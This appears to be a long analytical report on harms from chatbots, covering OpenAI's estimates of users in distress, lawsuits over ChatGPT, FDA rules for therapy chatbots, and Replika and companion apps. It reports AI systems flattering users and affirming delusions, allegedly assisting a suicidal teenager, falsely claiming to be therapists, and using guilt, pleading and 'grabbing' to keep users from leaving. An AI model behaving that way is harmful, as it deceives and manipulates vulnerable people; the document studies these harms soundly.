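### How many users are in distress

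In October 2025 OpenAI estimated how many people show signs of serious distress in their conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives the results as shares of weekly users. There were more than 800 million of these at the time, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI reveals over 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly* (2025), which gives the following minimum numbers of people:

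| What the conversations indicate | Share of weekly users | People in a week |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | About 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | About 1.2 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | About 1.2 million |

Adding these rows together would double-count people who show more than one kind of sign. The rows also do not give a total for the year, which could be much higher if different people are in distress in different weeks.

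The numbers are also sensitive to errors in detection. OpenAI says it has to accept some false alarms to find a useful share of such rare conversations. Suppose 0.05% of users showed signs of psychosis or mania, and OpenAI's method caught 80% of them but wrongly flagged 0.03% of everyone else. It would flag 0.07% of users, and more than two in five of those flags would be false alarms.

Even perfect counts would not show that ChatGPT made anyone ill. Among 800 million users, many would have psychosis or suicidal thoughts even if chatbots did not exist, and some people presumably turn to ChatGPT because they are already unwell. The estimates also describe what users wrote, not how ChatGPT replied. To measure its effect, researchers would need to compare its users with similar people who did not use it, or who used a less flattering version.

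OpenAI made a comparison of that kind in its April 2025 A/B test, but such a test is probably too small to detect an effect on psychosis. If each version had 100,000 users, about 70 in each group would show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. A 20% increase would add 14 people, and two groups of that size often differ by a dozen by chance. The full release reached enough people, but it lasted only a few days, and a delusion may take weeks to develop.

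### What the evidence on delusions shows

The controlled experiments on flattery described earlier dealt with ordinary conflicts. It would be unethical to assign people at risk of psychosis to a flattering chatbot for a month, so the evidence on delusions relies heavily on individual chat logs.

Allan Brooks's chat log is among the most detailed. The Florida Attorney General's Office's *Complaint* (2026), which relies on press reports, describes how Brooks, who had no high school diploma, began discussing mathematics with ChatGPT. Over several weeks, it told him that he had broken modern cryptography and that a security agency was probably watching him. When he asked whether it was only role-playing, it replied that it was not and that he was not hallucinating.

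Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, examined the log. By his count, 86% of the communications showed ChatGPT agreeing with Brooks, and 91% contained flattery. Those figures are hard to interpret without knowing how often it agrees with people who stay well. A Washington Post analysis of 47,000 ChatGPT conversations, which Florida also cites, found "yes" about ten times as often as "no", so a high rate of agreement may be normal.

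Brooks's requests for a reality check are better evidence. He doubted the theory and asked ChatGPT, which alone had seen all of his work. A language model writes each reply to fit the conversation so far, so after many affirmations, the best fit is often another affirmation. Memory can then carry the idea into new conversations. OpenAI has seen cases in which memory made the effects of sycophancy worse, though it has no evidence that memory increases sycophancy in general.

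This better explains how a chatbot could sustain a delusion than how a delusion begins. Brooks's log shows that he tried several times to test the belief and that ChatGPT gave him the wrong answer, but it cannot show whether he would have become convinced of something else that month without ChatGPT.

Newer models do better on OpenAI's own tests. On more than 1,000 difficult conversations about mental health, an automated grader judged 92% of the October 2025 model's replies acceptable, up from 27% for the previous version of GPT-5. On emotional reliance, the score rose from 50% to 97%. Clinicians who compared the new model with the older GPT-4o found smaller gains, with 39% fewer undesirable replies on mental health and 42% fewer on emotional reliance. The clinicians agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time.

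OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* explains that the company built its new tests around cases that its existing models handled badly. This makes the tests demanding, but it also favors the newer model, which would probably do better on cases chosen for its predecessor's mistakes even if it were no better overall. The tests also don't measure sycophancy as such, since a model could refuse to endorse a belief in thought-stealing aircraft and still tell the bookkeeper that her plan was brave.

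### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, 16, died by suicide in April 2025 after long conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI in a California state court that August. They allege, according to Florida, that ChatGPT told him it would not try to talk him out of his feelings and helped him write a suicide note. When he wanted to leave a sign that might lead someone to stop him, ChatGPT allegedly asked him not to.

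Florida links his death to the flattery that OpenAI admitted in its first account, but that admission concerned an update released more than a week after he died. By Florida's own chronology, he died on the day of a conference interview published in mid-April. The admission therefore does not prove that the earlier version was too agreeable, and the parents would need other evidence of that, such as the conversations.

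The Raines' complaint is about more than agreeableness. OpenAI trains its models to direct suicidal people to crisis lines, so if ChatGPT replied as the parents allege, it broke OpenAI's rules as well as being too compliant. The company has acknowledged that long conversations are particularly difficult for its safeguards. Like Sewell Setzer's case, this one involves both ordinary design and replies that almost nobody would defend.

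OpenAI could argue in its defence that users like Raine break its terms of use. OpenAI says that people under 18 need a parent's or guardian's permission to use ChatGPT, according to AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026). A company can also forbid people to use its chatbot for self-harm or to bypass its safeguards. If a user deliberately bypasses a safeguard, it seems fair to hold the company less responsible for what follows.

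The defence is stronger in contract disputes than in injury cases. In product liability cases, American courts generally ask whether the maker could have foreseen the misuse, and a company that tests its chatbot's replies about suicide has plainly foreseen that suicidal people will use it. The user's breach might still reduce the damages. But if it defeated the claim, a company could escape liability by prohibiting whatever its product handles worst, and the people most likely to break a rule against discussing self-harm are the ones the safeguards are meant to protect.

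Terms of use are an even weaker defense against claims over harm to people who never accepted them. Florida cites the case of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his 83-year-old mother and then himself after ChatGPT allegedly supported his belief that she was poisoning him. His agreement with OpenAI could not have waived her rights.

### Florida's suit

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026. *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (Florida Attorney General's Office, 2026) calls this the first such suit by a state and also mentions a separate criminal investigation into a shooting at Florida State University. The civil suit has ten counts, and most of those related to manipulation rest on one of three theories.

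| Theory | What the state must show | What Florida alleges |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive practice | A statement, omission or practice likely to mislead a reasonable consumer, to the consumer's detriment | OpenAI called ChatGPT safe and adequately tested, and did not warn of its dangers |
| Unfair practice | Substantial injury that benefits do not outweigh and consumers could not reasonably avoid | OpenAI offered features that promote compulsive use, without adequate age checks or safety tests |
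| Design defect | A product less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or one whose risks outweigh its benefits or that a reasonable alternative design would have made safer | ChatGPT suggests self-harm and violence unprompted, and fosters addiction in teenagers |

The remaining counts include negligence, failure to warn, fraud, public nuisance and the collection of children's data without parental consent.

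Deception is probably the easiest theory to prove, because it mainly concerns what OpenAI said about ChatGPT. The state does not have to show that flattery caused a particular death. The free speech argument in the Character.AI case is also less of an obstacle, since the First Amendment does not protect misleading advertising. But the remedy may be weak. OpenAI could comply by promising less and warning more, and Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment suggests that a chatbot would still influence people who had been warned about it.

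Unfairness fits sycophancy better, since it covers a harmful design even if the company describes it honestly. A state would argue that the bookkeeper could not reasonably have avoided her loss because she could not have known how freely the chatbot gave praise. The company would reply that she could have asked for criticism. OpenAI lets users adjust ChatGPT's manner with custom instructions, but this helps only people who already suspect they need it.

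The state would also have to weigh the injury against the product's benefits. This would be fairly simple for the April update, because OpenAI had a less flattering version and restored it within days. It would be much harder for ordinary sycophancy, because nobody has shown exactly how much encouragement could be removed before ChatGPT became less useful. Florida's design-defect count is vague on this point, proposing the same chatbot without the harmful features and with more safety testing.

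Florida also alleges that OpenAI designed sycophancy to manipulate users into longer conversations, which bring in more training data and paid subscriptions. OpenAI describes the April behaviour as unintended. Both could be partly true, because a company can reward approval for commercial reasons without wanting the extreme result. Florida can avoid much of this dispute because its consumer law treats a violation as wilful if the company knew or should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive. OpenAI's statement that it had discussed the risk beforehand is useful evidence that it knew or should have known.

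The maximum penalty is $10,000 for each wilful violation, so the total depends on how a court counts violations. If one misleading advertisement is one violation, the penalty is trivial for OpenAI. If each person misled counts separately, misleading a million Floridians would bring the maximum to $10 billion.

Florida's suit is less useful as evidence about manipulation because it combines very different harms. A lawyer who files invented case citations has relied on an ordinary error, and a gunman who asks about weapons is misusing the product. Consumer law doesn't require Florida to separate these from Brooks's delusion. This helps the prosecutor, but a verdict against OpenAI might not settle whether flattery alone is unlawful.

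### The eight states

On 14 October 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits against OpenAI in their own courts. All but Arizona have Republican attorneys general, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). People's Daily Online's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that the states accuse OpenAI of making ChatGPT overly agreeable so that people would trust it and spend more time with it. The states say ChatGPT then abuses this trust by reinforcing delusions and giving dangerous medical advice.

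All eight rely on consumer protection law. Carolino (2026), in *OpenAI faces suits for harming kids in Iowa, Kansas, Nebraska, West Virginia*, lists Iowa's Consumer Fraud Act, the Kansas Consumer Protection Act and West Virginia's consumer protection laws. Nebraska also cites its deceptive trade practices statute and its Age-Appropriate Online Design Code Act, which is aimed at the design of online products for children.

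*Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT* (Opsahl, 2026) reports that Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho and Montana accuse OpenAI of misleading statements about safety, while Iowa also complains of missing warnings and restrictions in its petition. These states emphasize deception, and product defect is much less prominent in their claims than in Florida's suit or the private case over Sewell Setzer's death.

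OpenAI replies that it has industry-leading protections for young people and that no system can be perfect. In August 2026 it introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers, and AsiaOne notes that all the states' allegations may concern events before then. The advocacy group Common Sense Media found that some of the new protections did not work as intended. OpenAI also says that teenagers spend an average of less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT. This is reassuring about the typical teenager, but the average can stay low even if a small number talk to it for hours every night.

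These suits are good evidence that existing law already covers AI manipulation. EPIC, an American privacy organisation, draws that conclusion in *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*, and Calvert (2026), in *Why Regulate Chatbots?*, expects Florida's suit to serve as a model for other plaintiffs. A state can demand internal documents and sue over a practice that affects thousands of people, even if none of them has a strong case alone. Such suits can also win large settlements. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay $18 billion and strengthen its child-safety measures to settle nearly every state's claims over social media. But states act after people have been hurt, and they chose OpenAI partly because grieving families had already made its product notorious.

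### A general assistant instead of a companion

The makers of a companion app intend people to become attached to it, so they can hardly claim that they didn't foresee attachment. OpenAI said in May 2025 that deeply personal advice had not been "a primary focus" for ChatGPT and that it had seen less of this use a year earlier. It is therefore plausible that OpenAI didn't foresee the early harms, but this defence is weak for harms that occurred after it published its own estimates of emotional reliance.

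People may also trust praise more from an assistant than from a fictional character. Character.AI users know that a queen from a television series has no expertise in cryptography, but Altman promoted GPT-5 as a team of experts with doctorates. Confirmation from an apparent expert looks like evidence for a theory, so flattery can harm users who have no emotional attachment to the assistant, as it did the bookkeeper.

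The remedies are also harder to design. Character.AI could stop minors from having open-ended conversations and remain an entertainment product, but the same restriction on ChatGPT would also stop them from getting help with homework. Encouragement that helps a nervous student finish an essay can keep another user working on a delusion, and the two conversations may be hard for the model to tell apart for the first hour. Laws that apply only to companion chatbots may not cover a general-purpose assistant like ChatGPT.

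The deaths and delusions in these cases are on record in court filings, although most of the people in OpenAI's estimates remain anonymous. The harm fits the category of an unfair practice whether or not ChatGPT malfunctioned. Florida's consumer law forbids such practices but does not require OpenAI to report injuries. The courts have yet to decide whether the company is liable for those injuries.

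## Chatbots used as therapists and the limits of medical device law

Some of the people OpenAI counted as in distress were presumably using ChatGPT for something close to therapy. If a company sold a chatbot to treat depression, American law would class it as a medical device, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) would normally have to review it before sale. A general assistant can give the same replies without FDA review, because its maker does not offer it as a treatment.

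### Intended use

American law defines a medical device partly by whether its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent a disease or other condition. FDA's *Executive Summary for the Digital Health Advisory Committee Meeting* (2025) explains that intended use means the objective intent of the people legally responsible for the product's labelling. Regulators can infer that intent from what those people say about the product, from its design, and from how they distribute it.

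A company that builds a depression questionnaire and a course of cognitive therapy into its product therefore can't avoid the law by leaving the word "depression" out of its advertisements. But the design of a general assistant doesn't indicate any particular use, and people ask the same assistant about despair and spreadsheets. Singh, Vecchione and colleagues (2025) argue in *Comment to the FDA on Generative AI-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* that people's everyday use of chatbots for emotional support complicates the idea of intended use.

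A chatbot's own replies make it harder to determine what the product is for. Two researchers told the FDA that many chatbots falsely claim to be licensed therapists, according to the agency's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025). If a character on a companion app introduces itself as a psychologist, a regulator could treat that as evidence of the product's intended use. The company could answer that none of its staff wrote the sentence and that it disclaims offering therapy in its terms of use.

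The FDA also limits its attention to software that could endanger patients "if the device were to not function as intended". That makes sense for a heart monitor, but a chatbot designed to be warm and agreeable may be most dangerous to a depressed person when it functions as intended. Once a product is under review, the FDA does consider this harm and lists worsening symptoms among the risks of these devices, but the difficulty is getting the product reviewed at all.

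### The general wellness policy

In 2016 Congress excluded from the legal definition of a medical device any software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to disease. According to FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), the agency does not intend to check whether low-risk products intended only for general wellness are devices. It also does not intend to enforce the rules on review before sale or on reporting injuries afterwards for these products.

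Much depends on how a company words its claims. It may claim that its app relieves stress or boosts self-esteem, but not that it treats an anxiety disorder. It may also claim that software that tracks sleep, work and exercise "may help living well with anxiety" as part of a healthy lifestyle. The same anxious person could download the app because of any of these claims.

A product fails the low-risk test if it is invasive, implanted, or involves a technology that may endanger people without specific regulatory controls. The FDA's examples of risky products include sunlamps, lasers and devices that stimulate the brain with electricity, but nothing that works through conversation. A regulator could still argue that a chatbot fails the test, because the FDA tells companies to consider whether it already regulates products of the same type, and it does regulate computerised behavioural therapy.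 But the company makes the first judgment about its own product, and it has an incentive to decide that conversation is low-risk.

The FDA last revised the policy on 6 January 2026. In *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) call it unusual for the agency to make such changes without first seeking public comment. The revision mostly affects wearables, according to the law firm Honigman's *FDA's Recent Updates to General Wellness and Clinical Decision Support Policies*. For example, a wristband that estimates blood pressure can now qualify under certain conditions.

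One new passage in the policy might matter for chatbots because it excludes products whose functionality includes references to specific diseases or guidance on treatment. Read literally, it would exclude any wellness chatbot that discussed depression when a user brought it up. But the passage comes straight after the rules on sensors, and the FDA allows some references to disease elsewhere in the policy, so a company could fairly argue that the passage doesn't apply to its chatbot.

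### Software that advises clinicians

The 2016 law also exempts some software that helps clinicians make decisions. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) lists four criteria, all of which the software must meet:

- It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart trace.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
- It gives recommendations to a health care professional.
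- It lets that professional independently review the basis for the recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

Suppose a program suggests three antidepressants for a patient and shows the guidelines it used, the studies behind them and the gaps in the patient's record. A psychiatrist can check all of this and choose a fourth drug. If she had to decide within seconds, the software would not qualify, because she would have no time to check it. The FDA bases this partly on automation bias, people's tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestions.

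The exemption assumes that a clinician who can see the reasons will judge them soundly. That is a fair assumption for a program that applies a published formula, but a less safe one for a language model that tends to agree with its user. Suppose the psychiatrist suspects bipolar disorder and writes her notes with that in mind. The model lists bipolar disorder first, cites real guidelines and picks out the passages in her notes that support the diagnosis. She reviews the basis and finds it convincing, though much of it restates her own opinion.

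Anthony Becker, a military psychiatrist, warned the FDA's advisers about this tendency in November 2025. He added that models can express high confidence about questions that have no correct answer. The FDA recommends that developers describe their methods, data and limitations in plain language, which should help clinicians catch factual errors. These descriptions may do less against flattery. Ibrahim and colleagues warned people about flattery and it still influenced them, though those people were not assessing patients.

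This exemption does not cover software for patients. The FDA considers software a device if it gives patients, rather than clinicians, recommendations about a disease, but the agency may choose not to enforce the rules if the risk is low. The law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA again left decision support for consumers largely unaddressed.

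### Two chatbots, one reply

Suppose a woman with depression tells a chatbot that seeing her friends exhausts her and that she wants to stop answering their calls. The chatbot praises her for protecting her energy and suggests muting them. She takes the advice, and over the next two months she sees almost nobody, gets worse and is admitted to hospital. The chatbot's reply contained no false statement, and many people would find it kind.

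Two companies sell chatbots that run on the same model and would have given her this reply. One company sells its chatbot as a treatment for depression, and the other sells its chatbot as a general assistant.

| | Sold as a treatment for depression | Sold as a general assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Is it a medical device? | Yes, because of its maker's claim | Probably not |
| Must the FDA review it before sale? | Yes, probably as a new type of device | No |
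| Must its maker report adverse events to the FDA? | Yes, certain types | No |

Review would require evidence that the treatment was safe and effective. A trial that followed patients for long enough might show that they were withdrawing from their friends, though review would not guarantee that anyone caught the problem. Reporting would help too, because device manufacturers must report certain adverse events as well as product problems. The clerk's admission to hospital could therefore be reportable even though the software had worked properly. But the manufacturer would first have to learn of it, and the FDA encourages but does not require doctors and patients to report such events.

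The maker of the general assistant has neither duty. A third company could sell the same software as a stress reliever under the wellness policy, and the FDA would not expect that company to meet either duty.

European medical device law also starts from the purpose the manufacturer gives its product, so it would probably not cover the companion app in Ghent. The AI Act's ban on harmful manipulation differs mainly in that it applies whatever a product is for.

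### The advisory committee and what followed

On 6 November 2025 the FDA asked its Digital Health Advisory Committee, a group of outside experts, how it should assess generative AI devices for mental health. By then the agency had authorised more than 1,200 devices that use AI, none of them for mental health, and fewer than twenty digital mental health devices without AI. The chair, Ami Bhatt, said at the start that the meeting would not cover broadly available AI tools, which were the products most people were using.

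FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee considered a hypothetical chatbot that a doctor would prescribe to adults with major depression who were not in therapy. Patients would use it alone at home. FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) records that the committee saw benefits, including earlier treatment and better access in rural areas. The committee wanted a clinician to examine patients before prescribing the chatbot and to agree on a plan with them in case their symptoms got worse. It also wanted the prescriber to be able to see how patients were using the chatbot.

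The FDA then made the scenario riskier by supposing first that the chatbot was sold without a prescription and then that it diagnosed people by itself. The committee was more comfortable with a chatbot treating mild symptoms than moderate or severe depression. It mentioned that symptoms could worsen and that people could form unhealthy attachments to a chatbot they had come to see as human. It also asked for long, high-quality trials run by independent investigators. *FDA questions on genAI-enabled chatbots*, from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals, reports that the committee hesitated to recommend the technology for higher-risk patients without a clinician's oversight.

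When the FDA asked the expert committee about children with depression, its members were silent at first. "Our committee is so concerned that we don't know what to say," Bhatt told the agency, as Law360 reported. The committee eventually asked for large trials and for devices developed separately for each age group.

Several speakers wanted the FDA to look beyond products sold as treatments. Sneha Dave, who runs a patients' organisation, asked it to regulate AI companions as medical devices. Diana Zuckerman, president of a health research organisation, argued that the line between wellness and treatment is flawed because a vulnerable user can move quickly from a mild problem to a crisis. The product's advertising and legal status stay the same when that happens.

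The agency's main response was a discussion paper on generative AI devices of all kinds, announced on 18 August 2026 (FDA, 2026). The law firm Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach* describes the paper's central proposal as a framework that grades a device by how clinically significant its output is and how independently it acts. The discussion paper also raises the idea of testing devices somewhat as medical schools test trainee doctors, first on benchmarks and then in clinical practice. Companies would still have to show that their devices are safe and effective (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026).

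A general assistant that advised the hotel clerk at four in the morning would score high on independence, and perhaps on clinical significance, if the framework covered it, but the framework grades only devices. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the two scales but asks the FDA to keep excluding software that falls outside the legal definition of a device.

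None of this is binding yet. FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* describes the paper as neither draft guidance nor a proposed change of policy. The paper had received more than 500 comments by November, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Moen (2026), in *Is AI Therapy FDA Approved?*, checked the FDA's list of AI devices in late September and found 1,614 authorisations, but still no generative AI product for a mental health condition.

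### Do therapy chatbots help?

The best-known evidence in favour is the 2025 randomised trial of Therabot, a chatbot from Dartmouth College. Nicholas Jacobson, who leads the project, told the committee that his team had first trained models on peer-support forums and then on psychotherapy transcripts. Both attempts produced unsafe or ineffective replies. The team then had experts write training conversations based on cognitive behavioural therapy. In the trial, the resulting chatbot led to strong improvements in symptoms of depression, anxiety and eating disorders.

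A randomised trial is far better evidence than a chat log, but its value depends on what the comparison group received. The FDA's committee doubted that a waiting list was a suitable control for such studies. People in mental health studies often improve because they expect to, or because they are getting attention. The FDA therefore prefers a sham treatment, which matches the real one except for the therapy.

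In an invented example, depression scores fall by 6 points among people who use a therapy chatbot and by 3 among people on a waiting list, so the chatbot seems to lower scores by 3 points. If a third group talked to a friendly chatbot that offered no therapy, and their scores fell by 5 points, the therapy itself would account for only 1 of those 3 points. The other 2 would still benefit patients, but almost any pleasant chatbot could provide that benefit, including one that flatters them.

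The evidence against using chatbots as therapists mostly concerns different products. William Agnew and Desmond Ong, the researchers who described chatbots posing as therapists, told the FDA that general-purpose models can reinforce delusions and give dangerous guidance. In their research, replies were especially unsafe when prompts involved delusions or suicide. Such tests don't measure what happens to patients who read the replies. Models also change quickly, and OpenAI's own tests, described earlier, found that replies on mental health had improved greatly by October 2025.

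The two bodies of evidence are compatible, because a chatbot that specialists build and test for one purpose may help people while a general assistant does harm in some of the same kinds of conversation. Therabot's success is not a reason to trust a general assistant as a therapist, especially because Jacobson's team got poor results until they wrote the training material themselves.

### If the alternative is no help

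Illinois went further than the FDA and banned AI therapy in 2025. Covington's *FDA to Convene Advisory Committee Meeting on GenAI Mental Health Devices* (2025) lists Illinois among several states that had taken up the issue. Any such ban has to define therapy, which raises the problem of intended use again. A definition based on what a company offers lets a general assistant continue a conversation that a therapy app has to end, while one based on what is said could cover a chatbot that comforts someone after a bad day at work.

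Opponents of stricter rules argue that these rules would take help away from people who have no other source of it. The libertarian magazine Reason (2025), for example, argues against treating mental health chatbots as medical devices because costly regulation would harm Americans seeking help. The need is large. The FDA says that 57.8 million American adults have a mental illness and acknowledges that many do not get consistent treatment. Someone on a six-month waiting list may have no realistic alternative to a chatbot.

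This objection is a strong argument against a ban and a fairly strong one against requiring every supportive app to pass a clinical trial. Strict rules could also drive specialised apps off the market, and their users would probably turn to general assistants, which may be worse and which nobody has reviewed for this purpose. Thomas Hull of Slingshot AI, which makes the wellness chatbot Ash, told the committee that well-designed models can bring meaningful benefits at low risk and that existing rules are enough.

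But the objection depends on the chatbot being better than nothing, which a trial would test. The hotel clerk might have been better off with nothing, because she would have kept answering her friends' calls. Disclosure does not resolve the question either. Hull said Ash repeatedly tells users that it cannot diagnose them, but Zuckerman doubted that patients who avoid therapy would heed warnings.

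The objection is much weaker against a duty to report injuries. Reporting does not take a product away from anyone, and it would produce some of the evidence that both sides lack. Under American law, most of the lowest-risk devices already need no review before sale but are still subject to reporting rules. The wellness policy waives both requirements. A better version would let companies sell supportive chatbots without review on condition that they report suicides and hospital admissions they learn about. Applying the same duty to general assistants would probably require a new law, since most are not devices.

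Stricter review could also make it harder for injured users to win lawsuits. Michael Abrams of the consumer group Public Citizen warned the committee that a company might use FDA authorisation as a defence if sued. The families in the Character.AI and OpenAI cases did not face that defence.

The FDA would probably have a record of the clerk's injury only if the chatbot was a device and its maker learned what had happened, or if someone chose to report it. The injury counts as an adverse event, which someone must prevent or report, only if the company sold the chatbot as a treatment rather than as a general assistant. Either way, to hold anyone responsible she would have to sue under the same product liability and consumer laws that the families and states have used.

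## Replika and emotional dependence on companion apps

Emotional dependence on a companion app can develop slowly, without a distinct event, such as a suicide or a bad update, that could prompt a lawsuit or complaint. Replika, which the San Francisco company Luka launched in 2017, is a useful example because researchers have studied both users' attachment to it and their reactions when Luka changed it.

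### What Replika sells

Luka markets Replika as able to improve people's emotional wellbeing, according to Reuters' *Italy's data watchdog fines AI company Replika's developer $5.6 million* (2025). The FDA's wellness policy would probably cover such a general claim. Each user gets a single companion, and basic conversation is free. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) lists subscriptions priced at $19.99 a month or $299.99 for life. Subscribers could make the companion a friend, partner, spouse, sibling or mentor and talk to it by voice. Users could also buy changes to its appearance, personality and knowledge. About half of users were in a romantic relationship with their companion.

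Attachment is therefore much of what Luka sells, and many customers come looking for it. They tend to have few friends offline or to be going through a hard time, such as a death in the family. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) summarises earlier research which found that people who depend emotionally on Replika often see it as having needs and feelings that they must look after.

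De Freitas and colleagues asked 101 Replika users on Reddit to rate their relationships. The users felt closer to their Replika than to a close friend, and only a close family member scored higher. These enthusiasts felt about as close to their colleagues as to apps and brands, so they may be more reclusive than most people. In a second survey, 120 users rated how much they would mourn various losses on a 100-point scale. Replika averaged 64, a pet 75 and a favourite brand 47. Neither survey shows harm, since people who would mourn something, such as a pet, are not necessarily worse off for having it. But the surveys show how much a company could hurt its users by changing the product.

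### The February 2023 update

On 3 February 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered Luka to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that children could reach sexual content in Replika. Luka responded by removing erotic role-play for users worldwide without warning. Companions that had flirted the day before now replied, "let's change the subject". Users on Reddit described heartbreak and rejection, and moderators posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. On 24 March Luka let people who had joined before February go back to the old version.

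De Freitas and colleagues analysed 12,793 Reddit posts from January and February. Negative posts rose from about 23 a day before the update to 141 a day after it, and positive ones from 24 to 60. Posts that mentioned mental health problems rose from 4 (0.13% of all posts) to 63 (0.65%). They found no similar shift in the same weeks of 2022 or around a later Replika update, so the change was very probably a reaction to the removal.

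It is harder to tell how many people this hurt. People who post on Reddit about Replika are not typical users, and a post can't establish a diagnosis. Of 100 posts that software had classified as sad, 65 explicitly expressed sadness, and 40 linked it to having lost the companion. The 321 posts that mentioned refunds outnumbered those about mental health by five to one. Some users were grieving, but many were reacting as customers who had lost something they paid for.

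In an experiment that supports the grief explanation, 320 users of companion apps imagined an update to their companion. Those whose companion turned cold rated the mourning they expected at 51 out of 100, compared with 8 for those whose companion stayed the same. An option to restore the old companion lowered the rating to 39. In another experiment, users expected to mourn even after an improvement. They imagined a more capable companion that could now love hundreds of other people at the same time, and rated their expected mourning at 40, compared with 14 for no change.

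Other research helps explain why such a loss is hard to get over. *When AI Companions Disappear* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work that Replika users could still open the app and find their companion's account, but some concluded that the companion was no longer the same entity. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) reports that users who thought such a change was reversible tended to keep trying to fix it. One user recognised this behaviour as addiction but could not stop.

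The update did what Luka intended, so nothing had malfunctioned. It also followed an order meant to protect children, although the order covered only Italy and did not require an overnight change for adults elsewhere. Regulators who want to make companion apps safer will face this problem repeatedly, because the users who most need protection may also be those most hurt by a sudden change.

### Dependence without a date

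The man described earlier stopped calling his friends over three years of evenings with a companion chatbot, so he would have no single date to put on an incident form.

Suppose his companion was a Replika and Luka removed a feature he relied on. A database could record the removal as a dated incident that caused his distress, but the three years of growing dependence that made it so painful would appear only as background, if at all. Anyone who read the record would conclude that Luka should have left the product alone, which might be fair but would leave out the original problem, his dependence.

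Researchers can still study the parts of this slow process that happen at a definite moment, such as when a user tries to leave.

### Replies to a goodbye

People often say goodbye to a chatbot before they close it. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) found farewells in 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations across three datasets, and in more than half of the longest ones. The company can tell from a farewell that a user is about to leave, and the app has one more chance to keep them.

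The team tested six popular companion apps: PolyBuzz, Talkie, Replika, Character.AI, Chai and Flourish. They collected each app's replies to 200 farewells. GPT-4o wrote the simulated user's side of a short conversation, and the team then sent a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now". Two of the researchers coded each reply for six manipulative tactics and agreed almost perfectly.

PolyBuzz used at least one tactic in 59% of its replies, Talkie in 57%, Replika in 31%, Character.AI in 26.5% and Chai in 13.5%. The average for these five apps was 37.4%. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, used none, which suggests that a company can build a companion app without them. The tactics appeared after only four exchanges, so they did not depend on a long relationship.

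The researchers then tested five of the tactics in an online experiment. The 1,161 participants talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes, sent a farewell and received either an ordinary goodbye or a manipulative one. They could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes.

| Tactic | Example used in the experiment | Share of manipulative replies in the apps | Average time people stayed |
|---|---|---|---|
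| Suggesting the user is leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 34% | 43 seconds |
| Implying that leaving is neglect | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% | 42 seconds |
| Pressing for an answer | "You're just going to leave?" | 20% | 55 seconds |
| Hinting at something the user will miss | "I want to say one more thing" | 16% | 98 seconds |
| Restraining the user | The companion grabs the user's arm | 13% | 63 seconds |
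| Ignoring the goodbye | Not tested | 3% | Not tested |
| None (ordinary goodbye) | "Goodbye and take care" | Not applicable | 16 seconds |

(The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies used more than one tactic.)

Every tactic kept people chatting longer, but not because they enjoyed it. Hinting that there was more to say made people curious, and the other tactics made them angry enough to answer back. In a sample of participants who sent at least one more message, 75.4% repeated that they wanted to leave. Many did so politely, and one reassured the chatbot that it had "been more than enough".

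In a further experiment, 1,137 people read one of these goodbyes and rated how they would react. Messages in which the companion grabbed the user's arm or pleaded made people much more likely to say they would stop using the app, warn others about it or think the company deserved to be sued. The curiosity hook had no such effect, although people recognised it as manipulative. Competition might therefore discourage grabbing and pleading, but a company that kept whichever message held users longest would choose the curiosity hook, which users resented least.

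These experiments show influence more clearly than harm. The participants had just met the chatbot, and the most effective tactic added about 80 seconds to the conversation. That matters little once but might matter if repeated every night for two years. Guilt did not explain why participants stayed, perhaps because people feel guilty about leaving only after a longer relationship. The researchers also do not know whether developers wrote such messages deliberately or the models learned them in training.

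### Do chatbots make people lonelier?

Fang and colleagues, a team from MIT and OpenAI, ran the largest of the trials described here. They asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person a mode (text, neutral voice or emotionally engaging voice) and a type of conversation (personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice). At the end they measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

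Overall, people finished the month slightly less lonely but also socialised slightly less. Every group used a chatbot, so the trial cannot show whether the chatbot caused either change. The researchers mention holidays and the season as other possible causes.

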